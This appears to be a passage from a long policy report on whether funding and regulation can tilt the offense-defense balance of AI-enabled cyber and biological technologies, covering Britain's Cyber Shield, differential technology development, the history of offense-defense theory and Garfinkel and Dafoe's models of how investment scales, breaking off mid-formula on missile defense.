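# Can Policy Tilt the Offense-Defense Balance of AI-Enabled Technologies?

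## What it means to tilt the balance toward defense

The offense-defense balance is the relative cost or ease of attacking and defending. The term comes from the study of war between states, but people now also use it for hacking, engineered diseases and online deception. Governments, AI companies and philanthropists fund defensive technology because they believe they can shift this balance, so that attacks fail more often or do less damage when they succeed.

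Britain's Cyber Shield is a recent attempt to tilt the balance toward defense. GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, announced the plan in May 2026. Its cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wants to run pairs of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) across government networks and critical infrastructure. A "red" agent probes a system for weaknesses while a "blue" one defends it, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC warned that attackers with AI can already do in minutes the scouting that used to take weeks, which might "increase the risk of advantage shifting towards the attacker". Ministers put £60 million into the project, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). They hope to have it running within five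 years and to make hacks like the one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover dramatically less likely, as reported in The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026).

Sixty million pounds buys engineers, software and computing time. It will reduce break-ins only if the owners of critical systems install the agents and trust them to change live networks, and if intruders have no easy alternative, such as a less protected target or a better AI model of their own. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, promised national AI-powered defenses and then added: "The actors will adapt. The threats will evolve." Whether spending on defense reliably reduces harm is also a question for funders of vaccines or of labels for synthetic images.

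### A ratio that belongs to one conflict

The offense-defense balance can change with the attacker's goal, even when weapons and terrain stay the same. In a hypothetical war described on the blog The Course Correct, one country wants to seize half of a mountainous neighbor's land. The invader must spend three times what the neighbor spends on holding it, so the ratio is 3:1 and favors defense. If the invader instead tries to take the whole territory, the neighbor has to spread its small population thin and spend more on defense, and the ratio falls to 1:1.

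So a statement about the balance needs three things filled in: the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and the pair of opponents. A bank can be cheap to protect from a thief who will take money from anyone and very expensive to protect from a foreign state that wants that bank's records. To tilt the balance toward defense, in the loose sense that will do for now, is to raise what an attacker must spend for a given result relative to what the defender must spend to prevent it. (Scholars have proposed rival definitions, and some doubt that anyone can measure the thing at all.)

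### One capability, two uses

AI made this a policy question because much of what it does well is useful to both attackers and defenders. In the same April 2026 speech, Jarvis said that Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, had found thousands of zero-days in tests on major operating systems. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Some of these flaws had escaped human experts and automated tools for over two decades. The same search produces a list that software makers could use to patch the flaws or a criminal gang could use to break in. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) about its work with the NCSC, reports the institute's findings on AI agents' rapid progress in realistic attacks and describes ways for defenders to use advanced AI to harden systems and detect threats.

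Biology has the same problem. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange gives the example of protein design. Designing a protein that worsens a disease is about as easy as designing one that blocks it, so better tools improve both vaccines and pathogens. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. They also report growing evidence from AI companies' security analyses that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks.

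If attackers and defenders have the same capability, whether the outcome is good or bad depends on which side has it first, how quickly each can act on it, and what else each needs. Governments and companies have some influence over all three.

### The case for speeding up defense

Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* suggests that one of the earliest attempts to tilt the balance toward defense may have been made by the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped besieged cities in order to make aggression impractical.

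The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* gave the idea its modern form and supported it with an argument. Bostrom argued that a ban probably won't stop a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not for a self-replicating machine that could escape into the environment, where a single breach could be final. People who cannot stop a technology may still be able to influence how fast it arrives and what arrives before it. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biology, he listed vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. He wanted defenses deployed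 before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers, because once many hold a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard.

That is differential technology development: influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce risk come before those that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned it into a principle for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, where governments pushed low-emission technologies ahead. In their own summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four kinds:

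| Kind | What it does | An illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | A method for making a virus more transmissible |
| Safety | Reduces harm by modifying the risky technology | Training an AI model to refuse requests for weapons |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is | A vaccine |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

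Cyber Shield belongs in the third row. The scheme works only where someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and they offer the scheme as one perspective among several. They also think it can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

Bostrom held that advancing offense and defense equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes the advance first and so gains a lead. Moulange disagrees, at least for biology. A pathogen copies itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. The attacker picks one agent out of more than 1,500 known to infect humans, and the defender has to prepare for all of them. So if both sides get an equally good design tool, the attacker gains more from it. Moulange seems right, because the balance depends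 on the resources each side needs to get a result, not only on the quality of its tools. A funder who wants to help defenders in biology therefore has to find work that helps them more than it helps attackers. Moulange suggests forensic methods that trace an engineered organism back to the laboratory that made it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the accelerating half of Bostrom's proposal its popular name, defensive acceleration, in essays from 2023 and 2025. The aim is to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before those that harm or outpace them. A critic of the idea makes one of the better cases for it in The Course Correct. Societies usually make a technology safe by releasing early versions, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. That doesn't work for an engineered pandemic, because the first failure may be the catastrophe.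 Forecasting is poor, and rules are hard to enforce, as with safety features on the benchtop machines that make DNA. A population with ready access to vaccines and treatments is harder to harm whoever owns such a machine, and attackers who expect to fail may not try. Some of this work also helps against natural hazards, as Bostrom mentioned in passing, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes.

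The idea now has influential supporters. The stated purpose of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense is to "advance defensive acceleration in biology", as quoted in The Course Correct. The same essay quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" of an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology. He called it conceivable that future technology could shift the balance toward defense, which is a weaker claim than enthusiasts make. In Britain, Moulange gives much of the credit to Matt Clifford, who defines the term so broadly that it excludes very little and even covers "building the infrastructure for the future where our values win".

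The Course Correct criticizes what it calls naive defensive acceleration, the belief that innovation by itself will bring safety. It does not object to vaccines or patches, but it counts anti-missile systems among the defensive technologies that can destabilize relations between rivals. It argues that peace depends more on diplomacy and alliances than on inventions, and that people worried about catastrophe have put too much of their effort into inventions. Supporters of defensive acceleration and their critics both want better defenses, but they disagree about how much those defenses change what attackers do.

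### Five levers

A government or company that accepts the case has five main ways to act on it.

A government can fund research. HM Treasury's October 2026 package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The package's Cyber Shield money includes a £25 million challenge fund for British firms.

It can buy and deploy defenses. The same package includes £70 million for a center that will use AI tools to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £65 million for biological surveillance and for vaccines, drugs and diagnostics against biological threats.

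A government can mandate security measures, but Britain has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In April 2026 the UK Government invited companies to sign a pledge to make cyber security a board responsibility, join a free warning service and require a basic security certificate from their suppliers. A minister wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses. The pledge opened in July with 60 founding signatories, according to SecurityWeek. A legal duty would also have covered companies that did not sign.

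Policy can give defenders differential access, which means letting them use a powerful AI capability earlier or more fully than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply the new British laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. Moulange thinks differential access is badly underused. He writes that the people who design countermeasures may have some of the worst access to AI, and that academics he knows went months without the reasoning models that paying customers had.

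Policy can also restrict attackers' tools through safeguards in AI models, controls on materials or delayed publication. This is the slowing half of Bostrom's proposal, and his doubts about leaks apply here too. Moulange points out that people have repeatedly broken model safeguards.

### A five-step test

Each policy lever acts at a different point between funding and outcome, and a failure at any of these points can prevent the outcome. The following chapters examine every program using the same five steps.

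1. The money yields a working defense. Cyber Shield has not got this far. Automated scanning of British networks exists in some form, but The Record reports that fully autonomous repair of flaws does not.
2. The people who need the defense deploy it. "The tool isn't the defence", as Moulange puts it. He asks of each new AI tool for vaccine work whether any vaccine developer wanted it, has heard of it, or could get it running in less than a month. Even a promising product can stall here: by his account GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then all but shelved it for a shingles vaccine based on the same technology.
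3. Attackers cannot cheaply get round it. They may move to another target, method or time, which criminologists call displacement. Or they may never have needed the route that the defender closed. One security tester quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* commonly finds weak passwords and faulty settings, and doubts that an AI agent would flag much of what lets intruders in.
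4. The work does not help attackers as much as it helps defenders. Help of this kind is dual-use spillover. Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, had a blunt way to check for it, which Moulange passes on: before developing a technology, estimate how long a rival power would take to turn it into a weapon, and how long a terrorist group with Al Qaeda's resources would.
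5. Measured harm falls. There are fewer successful attacks, or smaller losses, than there would have been without the money.

Overall success can be unlikely even when each step is likely to go well. If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of going well, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five go well is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. In real programs, though, a step can partly succeed. A patch installed on 60 percent of machines still protects those machines, and an attacker who has to switch methods may lose months.

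Tilting the balance "reliably" means that a funder can predict, for a stated kind of defense against a stated kind of attacker, that harm will end up lower than it otherwise would have been. These predictions must be right most of the time, even after attackers have had time to respond. The kind of attacker matters because success against car thieves may be little evidence of success against a foreign intelligence service. An unreliable defense can still be worth funding. For example, a one-in-ten chance of preventing a pandemic could be excellent value for money.

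The fifth step is the hardest to check because nobody observes what would have happened without the spending. Jarvis reported that the NCSC handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the year before. Earlier defensive spending may have failed, or it may have kept the figure from reaching 400, and the count alone can't show which. Engineered pandemics provide almost nothing to count, so evaluators have to rely on the earlier steps. Moulange would like to see randomized trials that give some expert defenders a new AI tool, withhold it from others, and compare their work. Funders could run such trials now to learn whether the tool makes defenders faster or better, but they would still have to guess what attackers would do next.

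## Why the balance is hard to define and measure

A funder who wants to tilt the balance toward defense must be able to tell whether it has moved. Political scientists have tried to measure it since the 1970s, mostly to explain wars, and they still disagree about what they are measuring. Most of the problems they ran into also arise with security software and vaccines.

### From Jervis to a ratio

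Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, made the balance central to the study of war in 1978 with "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". The dilemma is that when one country arms to feel safer, its neighbors feel less safe and arm too. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easy and effective, because even a peaceful country may then decide it has to strike first. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, counts the article among the most influential in the field, though he doubts its main prediction.

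Jervis split the balance into two questions. How much must a country spend on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack? And with the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike or to wait? The answers often go together, but whether striking first is better depends heavily on how each side deploys its weapons. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons help the defense if they are sure to survive a surprise attack, whereas bombers crowded onto exposed airfields give a rival a reason to strike first.

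Later scholars turned the spending question into a definition. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance by the resources an attacker must invest to offset the defender's investment. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, writes the ratio as Y:X, with the attacker's spending first, so a larger ratio favors the defense.

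Suppose a country spends $10 billion on troops and fortifications, and an invader would need $30 billion to get through them. The balance is 3:1 in favor of defense. The country then adds $1 billion of fortifications, which the invader can get around for an extra $200 million. The balance still favors defense at about 2.7:1, but the invader can cancel each extra dollar of defense for only 20 cents. Someone deciding on the next grant needs this second figure, called the cost-exchange ratio. The ratio may also change as both budgets grow, so Garfinkel (2019) uses contest success functions, which are formulas that give the attacker's expected success from what each side invests.

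A good ratio doesn't mean that the defender wins. An invader with $40 billion gets through at 3:1. Fearon thinks that scholars often confuse the offense-defense balance with the balance of power in this way. Many of them hold that tanks gave attackers the advantage in the 1930s, when Germany had worked out how to use them and its neighbors had not. Yet the usual view of the Cold War front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides understood tanks, is that the defense had the edge. So what Germany had may have been a lead in power, which would disappear when others caught up. The same reasoning applies to differential access. If a hospital's security team gets a powerful AI model three months before criminals do, the team is ahead for three months, and the balance may be back where it was once the criminals have the model too. (Three months may be enough to patch a great deal.)

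Fearon prefers a difference to a ratio. Let *A* be what a country can expect from attacking a given rival, and *D* what it can expect from defending against that rival's attack, counting both the costs and the chances of success. Anything that raises *A* − *D* tips the balance toward offense. A wider sea between the two countries, for example, lowers *A* − *D*. Unlike a ratio of costs, this difference includes what the country stands to gain, but it is harder to quantify.

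### Sorting weapons at Geneva

Using any of these definitions requires predicting how a war would go. Governments once tried something that looked easier: classifying the weapons themselves. About sixty countries met in Geneva in February 1932 for the League of Nations' disarmament conference, and many favored banning the weapons most useful for attack, so that every country could defend itself and none could invade. In April the conference asked committees of military experts to identify the most offensive land, sea and air weapons.

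The experts' answers depended on which weapons their own countries had. Britain and the United States had large fleets of battleships, and considered the battleship defensive and the submarine offensive. Countries with small navies tended to think the opposite. Germany's delegates considered weapons offensive if the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden them to Germany, such as tanks, heavy artillery and military aircraft.

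The special pleading had a real difficulty behind it. France needed offensive weapons for a defensive purpose, because it had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe and could help them against Germany only by attacking it from the west. The committees could not agree, Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference petered out the following year. A better definition would probably not have saved it, because Germany wanted the right to equal arms, France wanted security against Germany, and no list of weapons could satisfy both.

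Many scholars came to sort technologies in a subtler way, holding that those which make armies more mobile help the attacker and those which increase firepower help the defender. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested this view against railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and rejected it. As Blagden retells his argument, a defender also needs mobility, to rush troops to a threatened point and to counterattack, and an attacker also needs firepower, to break through before those troops arrive. Lieber also studied the wars that Prussia and then Germany started between 1864 and 1939, and argued that their leaders attacked to improve their country's position and used whatever technology they had. Even a fortress can help an aggressor, because it frees soldiers to attack elsewhere.

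That is a good reason to distrust any list of "defensive technologies", including lists of AI tools, but a weaker reason to doubt that defenses work. Lieber accepts that technology sometimes favors one side, but argues that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war." A vaccine saves lives during an attack whether or not the attacker knew about it. But some supporters of defensive acceleration also expect defenses to deter attackers who foresee failure. Lieber's cases are evidence against relying on that, at least when the attacker is a great power with strong motives.

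### The critics and the replies

In 1984, Jack Levy found that writers on the balance used the term for at least four things: how easy it is to conquer territory, what kinds of weapons exist, how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defense, and how much there is to gain by striking first. A hypothesis that is plausible for one of these may be implausible for another. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful for theory. He was right about the literature, but an author can avoid the problem by picking one meaning and keeping to it. Lynn-Jones (2001), a defender of the theory, came close to conceding Levy's point in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, which urged scholars to give up on a single balance and accept that there are several, which may differ between the world, a region and a pair of states.

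Circular reasoning is harder to get rid of. If a historian infers from successful invasions that the offense had the advantage, that advantage can't then explain why the invasions succeeded. Van Evera, one of the theory's keenest supporters, credited it in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) with "wide explanatory range and prescriptive richness", but he counted diplomacy as part of the balance, such as whether other states joined forces against an aggressor. Fearon objects that Van Evera's account of the nineteenth century relies almost entirely on British and German diplomacy, so the theory comes close to the claim that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. A funder can make the same mistake by calling a program a strong defense because attacks fell, then citing the strong defense as the reason they fell.

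Levy also considered what leaders believe. In the decades before 1914, Europeans remembered Bismarck's wars as quick, fairly inexpensive and decisive, and most decision makers expected the next war to be similar. Machine guns and barbed wire then kept the armies in trenches for years. If the real balance favored defense and the war began anyway, the real balance is a poor guide to what people will do. A defense can make an attack fail without the attacker knowing it exists, but it deters only people who know about it and believe it works.

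In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) argues that the balance depends mainly on strategic and tactical choices. In his tests, this theory did better than the orthodox theory based on technology. The German offensive of March 1918 illustrates how a change in tactics can help attackers. After a short, intense bombardment, small groups of infantry slipped past strongpoints and broke through the kind of trench lines that had held since 1914. Their weapons were mostly familiar, so technology alone explains little of the change.

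Glaser and Kaufmann had a reply to most of this. They assumed that both sides use their forces as well as the technology and geography allow, which separates the balance from how skilled a particular army is. They also thought that critics exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Military planners already estimate what force an invasion would need. This answers the problem at Geneva rather well, because planners can make the estimate for a whole campaign without first deciding whether each tank is offensive or defensive. Lynn-Jones reports that critics accused Glaser and Kaufmann of ignoring how the two sides' moves interact in war, and said that their ratio still included power and skill.

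Assuming the best possible play can also mislead, because many organizations do not install patches as fast as they could. A ratio that assumes they do describes what a defense could achieve, which may be far from what it will achieve. Fearon's position seems more useful here. He would assume best play when judging a technology in itself, but look at what the two sides are actually doing when judging a particular conflict, which is what funders usually care about.

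### The balance as a predictor of war

In *Offense-defense theory* (2005), Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney tested statistically whether shifts in the balance helped to predict the number of wars and militarized disputes in the international system over time. Their results cast doubt on the theory and suggested that other theories of international relations had real explanatory power. This is evidence against the claim that the balance is the "master key" to war and peace. It is weaker evidence that the balance has no effect, because measuring a cause badly tends to make its effect look smaller, and nobody has a good measure of the balance for the whole world in a given year.

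Fearon tried a measure that avoids some of the circularity. He judged the balance by how wars went once they had started, so he could examine separately how often they began. If wars between roughly equal opponents last for years and consist mostly of attrition, defense has the advantage, and if they are short and end in decisive battles, offense does. By this measure, defense dominated Europe from 1648 to 1789, and offense gained after the French Revolution. Jervis's theory predicts more wars in the later period, but wars were more frequent and on average bloodier in the earlier one, and the nineteenth century was extraordinarily peaceful.

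Fearon grants that some facts favor the standard theory. The major powers have been at peace with each other since the nuclear revolution, and countries that share a border fight much more often than countries that don't. But he suspects that strong offense can also discourage war. A king can fight over a province with little risk to his throne when defense dominates, but when offense dominates the loser may lose everything, so even greedy rulers hesitate. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends one of Fearon's later models and finds that welfare follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as attack gets easier. So a funder could shift the balance between two states and still not know whether harm would rise or fall. This worry matters less for thieves and terrorists, who seldom rule a state they could lose.

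Blagden tries to repair the concept of the balance by giving it a smaller role, as an intervening variable. Rivalry, greed or fear gives a state a reason to attack, and the balance then affects whether an attack looks feasible with acceptable losses. Blagden also does not assess technology separately from the environment where it is used. American weapons were less useful in the jungles of Vietnam than they would presumably have been in Central Europe, and thermal cameras might have made those jungles less of an obstacle. He counts human knowledge as part of technology, since people have to know how to make and use a machine.

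This version suits funders of defenses, who can rarely influence an attacker's motives and so have to work on the feasibility of attacks. But it can't be used to state a balance for "AI" or "biology" as a whole.

### Skill, value and Stuxnet

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, similarly argues that the balance in computer conflict can be assessed only for particular skills and technologies. She therefore considers sweeping claims about cyberspace misguided, including the view, then held by most scholars and officials, that it favors attackers. She defines the balance for a pair of opponents by comparing the value of an attack minus its cost with the value of the defense minus its cost.

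Counting the value of a successful attack to the attacker can change which side appears to have the advantage. Suppose a break-in costs a spy agency $30 million, and the target spends $10 million on resisting it. On cost alone, defense has a 3:1 advantage. But if the stolen files are worth $100 million to the agency, a successful break-in gives it a net gain of $70 million.

Slayton attributes hackers' frequent success mostly to organizational factors. Attackers tend to have simple goals and defenders tend to manage their systems badly, according to a policy brief on her article from Harvard's Belfer Center. The attackers' advantage shrinks as an operation becomes more complex, particularly when they want to break machinery and not just steal information. Her test case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Researchers discovered it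 in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. She estimates that it probably cost the offense more than the defense, and that it was relatively ineffective.

Another cost model of the same attack gave the opposite result, with the defender spending seven dollars for every dollar the attacker spent. For the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which knocked government and bank websites offline, the model's ratio was 424 to one. Its overall figure was $1.32 of defense per dollar of attack under one calculation and $131 under another. Analysts disagree about which side spent more in one of the most closely studied cyberattacks in history, so a cost ratio probably depends heavily on which costs the analyst includes. Analysts can easily leave out the attacker's years of intelligence work and the cleanup of computers that were never the target.

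Slayton's emphasis on skill also makes it harder to say whether AI favors offense or defense. An AI agent could provide the organization that a complex break-in requires, but it could equally do the dull maintenance that defenders neglect. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus on whether cyberspace favors offense, though scholars appear to lean toward that view, and it doesn't try to settle the matter. It examines only which way AI may shift the current balance, a question that is easier to answer and is the one a funder needs answered.

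### More than one opponent

All of these definitions assume that everyone knows who is attacking whom. The Course Correct drops that assumption. In its imaginary war, Countryland faces a ratio of 3:1 when it invades its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace. If Nationplace attacks instead, the ratio is 1:6, which favors offense, because Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its army for attack. The essay multiplies the two ratios to get a "compound balance" of 1:2 (3 × 1/6 = 1/2), and concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack.

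The compound balance is Countryland's cost of attacking divided by its cost of defending, multiplied by the same fraction for Nationplace. A product below one means that attack is cheaper than defense for at least one of them, but not necessarily for both. Suppose Countryland would pay $3 billion to attack against $1 billion of Nationplace's defenses, and $60 billion to defend against a $10 billion attack. The ratios of attacker's to defender's costs are 3:1 and 1:6, so the compound balance is one half. Countryland would much rather attack, but for Nationplace defense is ten times cheaper than attack. Knowing whether both are tempted to attack requires the actual costs as well as these ratios.

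Then Countryland builds a wall, which raises the cost of Nationplace's attack until that ratio is 1:1 and the compound balance is 3:1 in favor of defense. (The essay calls Nationplace the defender here, which must be a slip.) But the wall also runs along the border with a third country, Stateground, which has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. Stateground had never used them for fear that the disease would come back across the border, and the wall reduces that risk. The essay supposes that the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50. It then takes the geometric mean of the two pairs' balances, √(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.245, or roughly 1:4, so the system as a whole now favors offense.

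That sum is right too, but the 1:50 is an assumption, and the essay gives no figure for Stateground before the wall. If that figure was already worse than about 1:8, the average improved when the wall went up. The essay admits that nobody knows whether averaging is the right way to combine conflicts, and one catastrophic opponent may matter more than any average. Its example does show that a purely defensive project can remove another party's reason for restraint. This differs from displacement, which moves existing attacks to a new target, because the wall makes possible an attack that nobody would otherwise have launched.

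### The claim that the balance rarely changes

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks most of this worry is misplaced because the balance rarely moves much. He observes that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per capita rose and fell between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes.

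He offers two explanations. The first is that attackers also have to defend themselves: an invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security. So a technology that helps with attacking or defending may not change who wins. The second is that defenders adapt, and they can afford to spend more on stopping a weapon that threatens more. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than losing its carriers.

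Tabarrok's argument about adaptation is good, and forecasts of disaster often leave it out. But his figures measure harm after both sides have adapted, while the balance concerns how much adapting costs. Presidents may be as safe as before but far more expensive to protect. Tabarrok notes that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, a nearly fivefold increase, though he sees this as roughly in line with the growth of the economy and its move online.

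War deaths are also a poor proxy for the balance because they depend on alliances, ideology and the size of armies. On Fearon's evidence, they may even fall when offense gains an advantage. Critics of Tabarrok point to castles, which favored the defense until cannons could break them. They add that the damage a single violent person can do has grown enormously, even if the balance between states has not changed. Counts of security incidents are also hard to interpret because they rise when detection improves or more of the economy goes online. The doubling in nationally significant incidents that Britain's NCSC reported could reflect more attacks, better detection or both.

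A long period without a rare catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If an engineered pandemic had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 60 percent chance (0.99^50) of fifty years without one. Adaptation also takes time. A navy can design a countermeasure over several years of small losses, but a population can't do that during the first wave of a fast-spreading disease.

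### What a funder could measure

A funder needs some indication of whether a particular defense makes a particular kind of attacker's work harder, not a figure for the balance of a whole technology. Several imperfect indicators are available.

| Measure | What it can tell a funder | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-exchange ratio | Whether the next dollar of defense costs the attacker more or less than a dollar | How rich the attacker is, what the attack is worth to it, and whether it has another target |
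| Staged attacks by testers with a fixed budget | Whether a defense makes a known kind of attack slower or more expensive | New methods, and attackers with more patience than the testers |
| Speed and coverage of protection, such as the share of machines with a patch | Whether the defense has reached the people who need it | Whether attackers needed the route that it closes |
| Total spending on defense | What it costs to keep harm where it is | Whether the money achieved anything |
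| Attacks, losses and deaths | The harm itself | What would have happened without the program, and catastrophes that have not occurred yet |

Spending and harm are more informative when measured together. If losses stay flat while defensive spending doubles, the extra money may have offset an improvement in attacks, or it may have done nothing. Testers can help distinguish these explanations by staging the same attack each year on systems with and without the new defense. A funder can check the results against thousands of real cases of car theft or payment fraud, but there are no real cases of an engineered pandemic, so that evidence has to come from the cost of an attack, from exercises and from how fast protection reaches people.

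Whichever measure they pick, funders can guard against circular reasoning by writing down the attacker, the objective and the expected result before paying for the program. Otherwise, someone could decide afterward that whatever happened was evidence of a stronger defense.

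## How spending by both sides changes the odds

If the ratio of attack spending to defense spending is fixed, an invader that needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses needs $6 million to overcome $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) drops this assumption and examines how the balance changes as both sides invest more. It concludes that growth in investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. This matters for AI because a better tool has much the same effect as a bigger budget. For example, a program that doubles the number of flaws a team finds in a day has much the same effect as hiring a second team, and both attackers and defenders can use it.

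### From investment to success

Garfinkel and Dafoe write a contest success function with A for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's and E[S] for the attacker's expected success:

E[S] = F(A, D)

The attacker's investment, A, and the defender's, D, can be dollars, soldiers or hours of work. The attacker's success, S, can be the territory an army takes, the number of files a hacker steals or the chance of winning. A common function sets the attacker's chance of winning at A/(A + D). Two rivals with equal budgets then have even odds whether each spends a thousand dollars or a billion, and the odds stay the same whenever both budgets grow by the same factor. In other functions, the outcome depends on the size of the budgets as well as their ratio.

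Garfinkel and Dafoe use two metrics to measure how spending affects an attacker's success. For the ratio-for-success, they choose a level of success, find the smallest attacker budget (A) that achieves it against a given defender budget (D), and divide D by A. A higher number means an easier attack, the reverse of Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio. For success-from-a-ratio, they fix the ratio of the two budgets and calculate how well the attacker does as both grow.

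Their invasion model shows why the size of the budgets can matter. Suppose an army can attack a border at any of ten points. At most one unit of troops fits at each point, and every unit of defenders there wipes out two units of attackers. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets 0.1 units of defenders, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, because the attacker can now break through in two places. With four units each, the number falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, enough to stop the one unit that can attack there.

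The attacker gains at first by concentrating its forces where the defender is thin, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. These gains end at saturation, when the defender covers so many possible points of attack that few gaps remain. The Normandy landings of 1944 depended on gaps, and Allied disinformation forced Germany to spread its troops over many plausible landing sites. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that much larger armies on both sides would have let Germany defend each site more easily, while much smaller ones might have left the Allies unable to land enough troops.

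### The zero-day formula

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern when attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws. Let N be the total number of flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. If both sides search at random, the number of zero-days the attacker can expect is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, since it can't find more than exist. The rest of the formula is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, the results are:

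| Defender's effort | Expected zero-days if the attacker matches that effort | Expected zero-days if the attacker stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides increase their spending together, the attacker does best when each finds half the flaws. Up to that point, extra spending mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender has not found, but beyond it the defender already knows about most of what the attacker finds.

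General progress in AI and defensive funding have different effects, though people often confuse them. A new AI model that everybody can use raises both A and D, as in the middle column. A policy that funds only the defender raises D alone, as in the right-hand column, and in this model it always lowers S as long as the defender has flaws left to find. Each extra unit of defense removes A/N zero-days (half a zero-day in the table), whether it is the first unit or the last. So a government's money can help long before defense nears saturation, and the government doesn't have to know N, which nobody knows for real software. Britain's Cyber Shield is meant to raise D alone, but AI models will keep improving for attackers in the meantime, so both changes will happen at once.

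Searching for flaws may still help defenders too little to be worth the money. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers and defenders have seldom found the same flaws, so defenders' searching barely reduces attackers' supply. The formula gives a similar result when effort is low. If an attacker has found 20 flaws out of 10,000, the defender has to find about 500 to remove one of those 20.

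The outcome is worse if attackers grow and defenders do not. If D stays at 2, raising A from 2 to 8 increases the expected zero-days from 1.6 to 6.4. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that many companies are in this position because they run old software, understaff their security teams and install patches slowly. They have often avoided attack because there were too few skilled attackers to target everyone, and AI removes that limit. Growth on both sides would eventually favor defense, but that makes little difference to companies whose defenses do not grow.

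### Why missiles may be different

This pattern, in which growing investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later, is sure to appear if four conditions hold. First, full coverage of a point stops an attack there. Second, the defender can afford full coverage everywhere. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the condition of full coverage.

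They consider a warship that fires D interceptors, divided evenly among A incoming missiles. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets past them all hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is:

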